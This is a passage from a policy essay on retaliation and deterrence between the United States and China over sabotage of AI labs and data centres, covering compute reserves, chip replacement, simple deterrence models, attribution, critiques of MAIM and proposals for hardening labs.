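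Most of this reserve comes from other people's compute, and it may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two labs start with 20 per cent, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and reach about 80 per cent within five years. If the leading lab in the example already used 60 units, 30 of them for research, the same attack and handover would leave it 9 units for research instead of 30.

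The handover would also be slower in practice than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the attack. Chips in different places are harder to use together, and software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't automatically run well on Google's or Amazon's. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so a government could get most of what it needed from a few owners. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that the industry is also working on training models across several buildings and campuses, which would make scattered chips easier to combine.

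China's political system might let it move compute between companies faster, but Beijing couldn't requisition chips that its companies rent in Malaysia. In either country, the compute the lab gained would be taken from other AI users. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and a handover on the model's terms would leave very little compute for customers.

### Several labs as spare capacity

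The United States also has a reserve in its other labs, because no single lab dominates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. If OpenAI had lost all its compute that month, DeepMind would still have had about nine-tenths of the amount lost. The estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may already have had more than OpenAI.

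An attack can therefore ruin a company without doing much damage to the country's AI. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips for Anthropic's use. Destroying it would have removed about 42 per cent of Anthropic's compute, but only about 8 per cent of the five labs' combined compute.

This comparison understates how much computing infrastructure the labs share. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, both in Memphis, and Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic now depends less on Indiana, but one attack in Memphis could interrupt several competitors' work at once. Counting labs therefore overstates the number of independent targets.

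Merging the labs into one central government project wouldn't change how many chips an attacker could destroy at a given site, such as Colossus 2. The merged project might even recover faster, since its managers could move the most important work to other sites without negotiating with a competitor.

Hacking and insider sabotage are different because they can spread through a lab's shared code, accounts and management systems. If a hacker wiped or corrupted these in a central project, work could stop at every site, including the undamaged ones. If the country had separate labs, the labs that weren't hit would carry on. A country probably does best with several labs before an attack and a way to pool their compute afterwards, which the labs and the government would have to plan in advance.

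### Replacing chips under export controls

China would find it much harder to replace lost chips. ChinaTalk added up every known source of Chinese compute and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models seem to need, produced nearly the same figure. The strike model's 14 per cent comes from this work. The middle columns below are ChinaTalk's estimates.

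| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Replacement after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Depends on how well Washington enforces its new limits |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Possible, but slow |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Depends on Washington |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Only through more smuggling |

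About two-thirds of the total comes from foreign chips. Epoch AI puts the smuggled amount higher, at 660,000 by the end of 2025, and thinks most of China's compute may have been smuggled. When ChinaTalk made its estimates, controls on renting compute abroad were absent or easy to get round. Washington's November licensing rule may change that.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. If the United States and China each lost a tenth of the compute on their territory, the United States would need about seven weeks of Nvidia's production to replace its loss. China would need nearly five months of Huawei's production, or about four months with help from other Chinese chip makers. This comparison is rough because both companies' chips already have buyers and Nvidia sells worldwide.

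Huawei's chip output may fall further behind Nvidia's next year. About a third of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. But the difference is small for a single site, since the chips at Horinger equal about five weeks of Huawei's current production and those at Colossus 2 equal a little over three weeks of Nvidia's.

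Washington could change this by selling China more chips. In early 2026 it allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese customs officials initially blocked them, according to reports cited by TIME. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The United States would be very unlikely to approve such sales to a country whose data centres it had just attacked.

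The American advantage depends heavily on Taiwan's chip factories, which is the strongest reason to think that China could do serious damage to American AI. By the strike model's estimate, destroying the few most advanced chip and packaging factories would stop more than 90 per cent of new compute for years. But China would also lose its best source of smuggled and rented chips, and the economic damage would reach far beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, and Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

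The model's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible, partly because China would have to hit many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces that are less able to operate far from home, and would damage its own chip supply in the process. If the United States then responded in proportion, China would end up further behind than before. The argument is convincing for a large military attack meant to overtake the United States. It applies much less to hacking or to a few saboteurs, which the model doesn't cover, and a government that only wants to punish an American lab may not care whether it catches up.

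### Staff, stolen time and lost sales

The strike model covers only compute and assumes that researchers will still be there to use whatever replaces it. But an attack could kill some of them or lead others to leave. Foreign researchers have already become harder to replace. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the decline in the past year. The labs still have a large staff to draw on, however, and China would have the same problem if attacks made AI a dangerous profession.

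An attacker could also target a lab's models and research records, which new chips can't restore. If a lab trains a model for four months before discovering that someone has been corrupting the training, it may have to repeat all four months even though every chip is intact. If it saved weekly copies and can tell when the corruption began, it can restart from the last clean one, but it still has to redo everything after that. Such an attack could set one lab back more than the loss of a data centre would, while its competitors kept working.

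The United States probably does have more to lose if the setback is measured in money instead of months. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. If both groups had to shut down their services for a week, the two American companies would lose about ten times as much revenue. The national loss would be smaller if customers could switch to Google or Meta, but those companies would need spare chips to serve them.

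## What the asymmetry does to threats of retaliation in kind

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects it. The fifth premise of the common claim is that the West's rivals won't expect retaliation in kind, because a Western government that hit back would have too much to lose if the rival struck again.

### Two decisions

A small model shows how soft and hard targets affect a rival's decision to attack and the victim's later decision to retaliate. The numbers are illustrative, and the units measure how much a government cares about a gain or a loss.

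The rival attacks if

*g* > *p* × *h*

where *g* is its gain from the attack, *p* is its estimate of the chance of retaliation, and *h* is the harm that retaliation would do to it. With *g* = 4, *p* = 0.6 and *h* = 10, the rival expects a punishment of 6 for a gain of 4, so it holds back. If it hardens its labs and data centres until *h* is only 5, the expected punishment falls to 3 and it attacks, even though the victim is as determined as before.

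The victim retaliates if

*r* > *q* × *k*

where *r* is the benefit of retaliating, *q* is the chance of counter-retaliation, and *k* is the harm that counter-retaliation would do. The benefit might include slowing the rival's AI, discouraging later attacks and satisfying angry voters. With *r* = 5 and *q* = 0.5, the victim retaliates if *k* is 8, because the expected cost is only 4. If *k* is 12, the expected cost is 6 and the victim does nothing. Softer targets at home mean a higher *k*.

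The two decisions are connected because *p* depends on what the rival thinks the victim will do. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the victim expects to lose 8 in the next round and a 40 per cent chance that it expects to lose 12. The victim would retaliate only if it expected to lose 8, so *p* is 0.6. If a series of break-ins at Western labs then persuades the rival that 12 is more likely, *p* might fall to 0.3.

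| Situation | *p* | *h* | Expected punishment | Rival with *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Holds back |
| Rival hardens its own sites | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | Attacks |
| Victim looks more fragile | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Attacks |
| Both | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Attacks |

A rival that is hard to damage can also make the victim less willing to retaliate. Suppose 3 of the 5 units of benefit come from damaging the rival's AI and the other 2 from showing that attacks will be punished. If hardening halves the damage, the benefit falls to 3.5. The victim then no longer retaliates even when *k* is 8.

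The fifth premise is therefore right that a hard rival makes the punishment smaller and a soft homeland makes it less likely. But *h* and *k* measure expected harm, which depends on the damage each successful attack does as well as on ease of attack. If hardening cuts the chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, but each success does 40 units of harm instead of 20, *h* is still 10.

China has less compute than the United States and replaces lost chips more slowly, so it suffers more for each chip it loses. This is the main reason to doubt that China's protection, however good, would make American retaliation painless for China. But China may not suffer more for each site it loses. Colossus 2 has a larger share of American compute than Horinger has of China's, so American forces might have to disable two or three sites like Horinger to take away an equal share.

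*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, draws similar distinctions in its checklist for deterrence, which requires a threat to have capability, will and potency. Will means the resolve to carry out the threat despite the harm that doing so would bring to the country making it. Potency means a punishment that outweighs what the opponent stands to gain. Western governments could have plenty of one and too little of another, so calling their threats "weak" doesn't identify which is lacking.

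A more elaborate model gives gloomier results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When they play only one round, which leaves no time for retaliation, both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root finds that more rounds make the rivalry less stable, which is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other. Shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

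### Glass houses

In September 2015, senators wanted to know why the government wasn't punishing China for stealing the designs of American fighter aircraft. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, seems to have summed up the American problem when he suggested that they think about the old saying that people who live in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats*, 2016).

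Clapper's proverb was about hypocrisy, though out of context it sounds like an admission that America has more to break. He had just explained that the theft was espionage, and that the United States practised espionage too and was "not bad at it". When the committee's chairman, John McCain, called the remark astounding, Clapper replied that he was only saying that both nations did it. C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017) reported that he used the proverb again in January 2017 about the theft of federal personnel records, and again distinguished espionage from an attack. The proverb gives no reason to tolerate sabotage, although Iran could point to Natanz if Washington claimed never to have committed sabotage itself.

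The 2012 plan to hit back at Iran is better evidence for the fragility argument, because officials dropped it for fear of what would happen to American banks. In the model's terms, they thought retaliation worthwhile until they considered *k*. Goldsmith and Russell believe the same fear explains much of America's hesitation in other cases. It was reportedly a primary reason Obama hesitated to respond to Russia's information operation before the 2016 election. Admiral Mike Rogers, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told the senators in writing that rivals "could well count on deterring us in a regional crisis".

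Goldsmith and Russell suggest several reasons why even the country with the strongest armed forces might fear a contest of this kind. One is that hacking tools are cheap, so a weak opponent can keep attacking for more rounds than it could with missiles. A government that expects five more attacks has to count the harm from all of them in *k*, so the expected cost would exceed the benefit even if each attack were fairly small.

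Private ownership also complicates the decision to retaliate. In 2012 the next round of attacks would have fallen on banks that hadn't taken part in that decision, and a cabinet member argued their case. A president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack on OpenAI would similarly have to consider the harm to Amazon, Google and their customers. Beijing can overrule its companies more easily, but it would still have to take the loss into account.

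In one field, commercial espionage, private ownership did keep the United States from retaliating in kind. Chinese hackers stole American companies' trade secrets to help Chinese industry, and Washington didn't do the same in return. Goldsmith and Russell point out that it would have had no fair way to distribute what it stole. If American spies took a payment technology from Alibaba, for example, the government would have to decide whether to give it to Apple, Google or Amazon. A country with many state-owned firms doesn't have this problem. Nor does the problem apply to sabotage, because disabling a Chinese data centre leaves the government with nothing to distribute.

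Openness has a more lasting effect on credibility. When the United States discloses a loss from hacking, voters expect a response, and Goldsmith and Russell argue that each weak response leads other countries to conclude that they can attack America with little consequence. Secret retaliation does not change that conclusion in countries that never hear about it. In principle, public anger could make an American threat more believable by raising *r*. But Goldsmith and Russell found that visible responses were weak, though they were writing in 2018 about theft, propaganda and minor disruption. The destruction of a major data centre would create much stronger pressure to respond.

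### Other ways to hit back

A victim doesn't have to answer in kind. Clapper told the senators that a response needn't be "a cyber eye for an eye". Rogers said the economic measures taken after the Sony hack were a good way to show that the United States was prepared to do more than respond in kind.

Cross-domain retaliation can help with both decisions in the model. Suppose the rival has hardened its AI and would lose only 5 to retaliation in kind, but would lose 8 to a trade measure. If the rival still thinks retaliation is 60 per cent likely, the expected punishment rises from 3 to 4.8 and it holds back again. The victim can also choose a field in which it is strong, where counter-retaliation would hurt it less. The West's threat is then as strong as its best option, which may lie outside AI.

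The most extreme threat is nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to hack and disable an American AI project would have to consider this. But hardly anyone would expect nuclear war over a single data centre, so *p* would be tiny for all but the gravest attacks.

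People disagree about how specific the threat should be. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, told the committee that the United States would respond at a time, manner and place of its choosing. McCain objected that this was a list of options and not a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vagueness. They write that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for very destructive attacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly where the line is, and that no rival seems keen to find out. This argument probably works for the power grid, where everyone can imagine the consequences. It is weaker for AI labs, since no government has said whether it would treat wrecking a training run as an attack on the nation, and a hopeful rival might assume that it wouldn't.

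The exposure of private companies can also constrain responses in another field. Goldsmith and Russell report that the Obama administration long avoided severe sanctions over Chinese commercial theft, more because Beijing might punish American firms doing business in China than because it feared Chinese hackers. The export controls already in force also can't serve as a threat.

The fifth premise could still be true, since it is only about threats to retaliate in kind, but all of this makes it much less important. A Chinese planner has to consider everything the United States might do, and would take little comfort from knowing that a strike on Horinger was unlikely.

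### The danger of war

An attack on American soil could start a war, which Delaney thinks Chinese leaders may reasonably fear. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, Washington might see an attack as more serious than Beijing intended. The danger depends on the method of attack. Governments routinely hack one another, but a missile strike on another country's civilian AI would break with normal behaviour.

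The same fear restrains a government that wants to hit back. Work told the senators that Washington keeps decisions about retaliatory cyberattacks at the national level, as it does for nuclear weapons, because of the risk of escalation. Physical retaliation would be more dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that such attacks could stay limited to AI, and thinks missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. On that view, *k* for a missile strike is far greater than 12.

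If both sides reason this way, they will avoid large physical attacks and limit any exchange in kind to hacking and deniable sabotage. Nuclear strategists call a similar pattern the stability–instability paradox, in which fear of nuclear war makes smaller attacks feel safer. This is bad for the West, because poor network security and careless suppliers matter most in small, deniable attacks.

A long exchange of small attacks might still do limited harm. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both teams' AI development, but MIRI's writer had yet to see it stop either of them. Games with few players are thin evidence about real governments. But if real exchanges went the same way, both *h* and *k* would be modest, and a threat to join in wouldn't frighten anyone much.

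Retaliation in kind is least useful against a government that believes its survival is at stake. So far *g* has been 4, but if Chinese leaders thought an American lab was about to give the United States permanent dominance, stopping it might be worth 50 to them, and the certain loss of 10 units' worth of data centres wouldn't deter them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a state that strikes on uncertain evidence because it fears domination by its rival more than retaliation. Only the prospect of a much larger loss, such as war, could deter a government in that position, so it would hardly matter whose data centres were softer.

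### MAIM's critics and the reply

Some of the objections that critics have raised to MAIM also apply to retaliation in kind, but several don't.

Delaney's estimate shows how much MAIM depends on what the victim does. Delaney assigns a probability of 70 per cent to China fearing the loss of its power, 60 per cent to an effective Chinese attack and 60 per cent to an American retreat. Delaney considers the strategic case for an attack strong, but puts its probability no higher because leaders may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. Fear of the American response could lower that probability further.

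Suppose that a public promise of severe retaliation halved the middle figure. The chance that all three premises hold would then fall from about 25 per cent to

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 13 per cent

Delaney lists such a promise as an option for people who would rather the United States race ahead than accept MAIM. The promise raises *r*, because a president who broke it would lose credibility everywhere. In the first example, raising *r* from 5 to 7 would make the victim retaliate even at *k* = 12. The drawback is that the president might later have to keep the promise when doing so was a terrible idea.

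The remaining 40 per cent in Delaney's last premise isn't an estimate of the chance of retaliation, because an American government could refuse to back down and carry on building without attacking anyone.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear retaliation dependable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, good warning, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a victim could still strike back, whether the strike would work, and whether each side would stay in control of its own weapons. Retaliation in kind has a clearer red line, because the destruction of a data centre is a definite event, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual. Attribution is no easier, and a retaliatory strike could fail as easily as a preventive one.

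Their main objection to MAIM is that a victim can deter preventive sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They outline an alternative in which the United States commits itself in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They admit that this would be risky but aren't convinced that it would be riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM. They therefore think a Western threat to retaliate could undermine MAIM, but the massive retaliation they describe needn't be in kind.

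*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticises MAIM on other grounds. Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that neither side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The three feared that constant mutual suspicion would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

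Having hundreds of targets to hit is much less of a problem for retaliation than for stopping a rival's AI project, which requires destroying most of what the project depends on. Retaliation has to do only enough harm to outweigh what the rival gained from its attack, which might mean hitting one site or a few.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote another of the RAND objections, that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it. If so, MAIM would give a determined state little reason to stop. This objection doesn't apply to retaliation in kind either, because a government that refrains from sabotaging others keeps its own AI programme and so has something to lose by attacking. In this respect, the threat to retaliate is a stronger deterrent than MAIM's threat of sabotage.

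Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They add that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even when its assumptions did not fully hold, and that the race to superintelligence would cause suspicion and early attacks with or without MAIM. In their view, a ladder of small, clearly signalled steps is safer than unplanned escalation. A state that raced ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research.

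This is a fair answer to people who judged MAIM by the rules of nuclear retaliation, and it is probably right that much of the danger comes from the race itself. But it doesn't show that a state can sabotage its rival and escape punishment. The victim of a preventive strike can still hit back, and a cautious government would consider that before taking even the first small step. Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr argues that it reverses the Cold War's logic. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to strike first.

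Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while keeping the means to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict mainly by making American AI better able to survive it. Two of the three RAND critics thus propose strategies that don't depend on answering sabotage in kind.

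### Would a Chinese threat be more credible?

If the common claim is right, China should be able to make the more convincing threat. To test this, suppose the United States is considering sabotaging a Chinese lab, and Beijing threatens to do the same to an American one.

Beijing would have some advantages in retaliating in kind. American sites and networks are easier to study, and Chinese labs are likely to be harder for foreign services to infiltrate, according to AI Frontiers. The Chinese government also faces fewer legal limits. Clapper recalled that after the Sony hack, American lawyers blocked a cyberattack on North Korea because it would have passed through another country's networks. He doubted that America's adversaries would be so careful.

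China would also have more to fear from further retaliation, because it would struggle to replace lost chips. Suppose that Chinese retaliation has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that success would do 4 units of damage to the United States, which has plenty of compute. Suppose also that American counter-retaliation has only a 40 per cent chance of success, because Chinese sites are better protected, but that success would do 20 units of damage to China.

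- Expected harm to the United States: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2
- Expected harm to China: 0.4 × 20 = 8

With *r* = 5 and *q* = 0.5 as before, China would retaliate, because its expected cost is 4, which is less than *r*. Washington would therefore have good reason to believe the threat. But if sabotage were worth 4 to Washington, the threat wouldn't deter it, because even certain retaliation would cost it only 3.2. If each American success cost China 30 units instead of 20, China's expected cost would be 6 and it wouldn't retaliate.

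The result changes if Washington cares about more than compute. A week without AI services would cost American companies far more revenue than Chinese ones, and it would anger far more voters than losing some research would. Counting those losses could raise the harm from a successful Chinese attack from 4 units to 10, and the expected harm to 8. China's threat would then deter the United States even if Washington thought retaliation only 60 per cent likely. The softness of American labs gives China an advantage mainly if American leaders worry more about markets and customers than about their lead in AI.

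Washington also has less to gain from sabotage than Beijing does, because it is ahead and can slow Chinese labs through export controls, so even a fairly weak Chinese threat might deter it. A Chinese government that feared losing everything would be much harder to deter, even with a stronger American threat. This difference in motive could easily matter more than any difference in data-centre security.

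A closed government is not always more believable, either. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, and that Washington might therefore mistake a serious threat for a bluff. Censorship also allows Beijing to hide an attack and do nothing, which would be harder for an American president. This is useful if Beijing wants to avoid a war, but it gives an opponent another reason to think that China might not respond.

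### When the culprit is uncertain

So far both governments have known who attacked them. Clapper told the senators that, in practice, attribution means determining separately where an attack came from, who was at the keyboard, and who ordered it. For the theft of the federal personnel records, officials were more confident of some of these answers than others. Work said that when Washington confronted China over intrusions, Beijing sometimes replied that the hacker was in China but outside its control.

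Doubt about who attacked weakens both parts of a threat. In the first example, the rival put the chance of retaliation at 60 per cent. If it thinks it has only an even chance of being identified, *p* falls to 0.3 and it attacks. If the victim is 70 per cent sure of the culprit, and retaliation is worth 5 only when it hits the right country, the expected benefit is 3.5. That is less than the expected cost of 4 at *k* = 8, so the victim does nothing. It would have to be more than 80 per cent sure to retaliate, and surer still once it counted the harm of attacking an innocent country.

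AI could make attribution even harder. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced systems could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or attack without any clear operator. A third country could exploit the confusion. Russia, for instance, might gain if the United States blamed China for a Russian operation and the two leading AI powers began sabotaging each other's work. An accident could also set off this kind of conflict, because an ordinary fault at a data centre may at first look much like sabotage.

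It isn't obvious which side this hurts more. American investigators can draw on private security companies and allied governments, and they can publish evidence for others to check. China might learn as much in secret but would find it harder to convince anyone without revealing details of the attacked project. However, an American company may call in the government late or worry about what an investigation would expose, while Chinese officials can take over the site.

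A government that is privately sure who was behind an attack but can't prove it may find retaliation in kind more tempting than a public response. Sanctions work best when allies join in, and allies will want proof, while covert sabotage needs nobody else's agreement. But retaliation can deter the attacker only if it recognises the damage as punishment. If Chinese engineers mistook a retaliatory attack for a cooling failure, they would repair the equipment, and Beijing would have no reason to behave differently next time.

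## Hardening, shared exposure and government guarantees

Defences work even when nobody can identify the attacker, which is a good reason not to rely on threats alone. But building them can also change a rival's plans. The table compares the main proposals by whether they would make labs harder to hit, make Western threats more believable, or give a rival a reason to attack sooner.

| Proposal | Harder to hit? | Threats more believable? | Earlier attack? |
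|---|---|---|---|
| Raise labs to SL5 | Yes, for hackers and spies | Somewhat, since the country has less to lose in the next round | More likely while the work is unfinished |
| Bury or disperse data centres | Yes, for physical attacks | Somewhat, for the same reason | Slightly more likely |
| Treat attacks on key companies as attacks on the country | No | Yes, if rivals believe it | Less likely, apart from small tests of the promise |
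| Insure companies against war | No | Slightly | Little effect |
| Put labs under government control | Uncertain | Yes | Possibly more likely |
| Leave both sides exposed on purpose | No | No | Hacking more likely, missiles perhaps less |

### Raising labs to SL5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, sets out the fullest plan for reaching the top security level. Nevo, who helped write the RAND report that introduced the levels, wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year national effort. The NSA would help labs check their code, and other agencies would pay for tamper-resistant chips and develop ways to screen staff. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a hostile state would, including by breaking into buildings. Companies would learn about attack methods that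 no commercial tester can show them, and the systems' owners would have to fix critical faults quickly.

Nevo believes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and keep out the most capable states. Under his plan, the government would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $30 billion would buy about 0.8 GW, less than Colossus 2 has, even if the extra security cost nothing. So the plan would pay for perhaps one or two very secure sites, and most American compute would stay outside them.

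Nevo also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the country's emergency oil stockpile. Such a reserve might do more against sabotage than some of the costlier measures, because it would shorten an outage no matter how the attacker got in.

The usual objection is that so much security would slow the labs down while their competitors raced ahead. Nevo replies that the country needs the option of SL5, and that developing the tools doesn't oblige anyone to use them yet. Thiergart and colleagues take the same approach. That is a good answer to the objection about speed, but the tools don't protect a lab until it uses them, and a rival might notice when it starts.

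A rival may attack early if it expects to lose the chance later. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will need to stop an American project next year. If it does need to, a successful attack would be worth 20 units to it. It expects to lose 3 units from American retaliation. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of success today but only a 10 per cent chance once the lab reaches SL5.

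- Attack now: 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 1
- Wait, if the lab stays as it is: 0.4 × (0.5 × 20 − 3) = 2.8
- Wait, if the lab reaches SL5: 0, because an attack would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 and cost 3

Beijing does best to wait and see whether it needs to attack if the lab isn't going to improve its security, but to attack at once if the lab has begun moving to SL5. If Beijing expected to lose 5 units from retaliation instead of 3, however, attacking now would leave it worse off by 1 unit, and it would hold back. A believable threat to retaliate is therefore most useful while the lab is improving its security.

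The example assumes that damage done this year still matters next year, which favors attacking early. That damage might not matter, because new chips replace lost ones so quickly. Gradual security improvements would also give Beijing no obvious last chance to attack, whereas a sudden move to an isolated network would.

### Protecting the sites

SL5 would do little to protect the transformers and cooling units outside a data centre. The Gulf states have the most urgent reason to protect buildings, and the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease.

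An underground data centre would still need cooling equipment and power lines at the surface, and an attacker could shut it down by hitting those. The best argument for building underground is that the chips would survive. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, so an outage of several months is much better than losing the machines as well. Saving the chips would matter even more to China, which would have trouble replacing them.

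Underground sites would still depend on computers to control their cooling. In October 2026 attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing shops to throw food away. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, uses the case as a warning. It advises them to check, before buying power, cooling and control equipment, where it comes from and who can update its software.

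A defence bill that the House passed in July would go further by banning certain foreign-made chips and circuit boards from commercial data centres on military land. The Army objected that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). Supporters could reasonably answer that military land is the worst place for equipment the Pentagon distrusts. Both arguments would be stronger with a list of which parts have trustworthy substitutes. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to draw up such a list, with the cost and performance of each alternative.

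Dispersal reduces the share of compute that an attacker can destroy at once, though it doesn't make any one building stronger. Delaney lists dispersal and hardened data centres among the preparations for a country that intends to keep developing AI under attack. But the SL5 draft's single-building rule for model weights conflicts with dispersal, so a lab may have to choose between better protection from theft and from bombing.

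Air defences would help most in the Gulf. Missile attacks on American sites are much less likely, and an air defence battery stationed in Ohio can't protect a military base or an ally.

### A promise to defend companies

In March 2026, after Iran's first attacks on Amazon, CSIS's Emily Harding proposed that the United States declare it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She would keep the list of companies vague, to protect many of them without limiting the government's options, and have it respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force".

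Whether vagueness helps depends on how seriously rivals already take the government. Suppose a rival would gain 4 units by attacking any one of ten companies and lose 10 if the United States retaliated.

| What Washington does | Rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation | Expected punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names three companies | 80% for those three, 10% for the others | 8 or 1 | Rival attacks one of the other seven |
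| Names nobody, and rivals take it seriously | 50% for all ten | 5 | Rival attacks nobody |
| Names nobody, and rivals doubt it | 30% for all ten | 3 | Rival may attack any of the ten |

In the last case, a clear promise would at least have protected three companies. If Washington responded weakly to the first attack, it would probably do better to name a few companies that it is committed to protecting.

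A rival could test the promise with something small and deniable, such as a fire at a supplier, and would be unlikely to start by blowing up Colossus 2. If the government did nothing, it would show that its protection had gaps, but a massive response to a minor fire would be reckless, especially if investigators had blamed the wrong country. The government could prepare by deciding in advance on modest responses to modest attacks. Iran's later attacks on Amazon didn't test the promise, because the United States was already at war with Iran and hadn't adopted Harding's policy.

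Governments can make such a promise more convincing. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, suggests placing public officials in the major labs to improve cooperation. The officials might also help deter attacks, as American troops in West Berlin did during the Cold War, because a president would find it hard to ignore an attack that endangered government staff.

The most serious problem is that companies could draw their country into a war. If a hyperscaler builds within range of Iranian drones because land and power are cheap there, Washington would have to defend a site it didn't choose. *Corporations in the Crosshairs*, a wargame study by Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul (2026), found that business leaders can give governments critical information and other help in a crisis, but may put their commercial interests above national ones. The government could cover only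 sites that meet its conditions on location and security. That would give companies a reason to choose safer locations and improve security, though a rival could use published conditions to identify the sites that weren't covered.

A formal guarantee might also make the companies look more like part of the armed forces. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) lists becoming a target among the growing legal risks for technology companies in conflict zones. Harding doubts that legal distinctions would restrain Iran or Russia, and Iran has already attacked companies that had no such guarantee. The concern is more serious when the potential attacker cares how its allies and trading partners would judge an attack, as China probably does.

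*America's Endangered AI* proposes promising retaliation for the large-scale theft of AI secrets, ranging from sanctions and prosecutions to disrupting the attacker's infrastructure. That promise would be much harder to keep than one limited to destructive attacks. The essay cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft between 1995 and 2024, or about ten a year. A government that threatened to punish every such theft would soon fail to follow through, and rivals might then doubt its threats about sabotage too. It would do better to reserve its most serious promise for destructive attacks, which are rarer and harder to overlook.

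Harding's second proposal, to give companies more intelligence, has fewer drawbacks. Many companies employ people with security clearances, but they told Harding that the intelligence they get from the government is often thin, inconsistent or late. Companies also have to share information with the government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in March that much of this exchange relies on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share details of cyber threats. One congressional staffer guessed that letting the law lapse would cut the exchange by 80 to 90 per cent.

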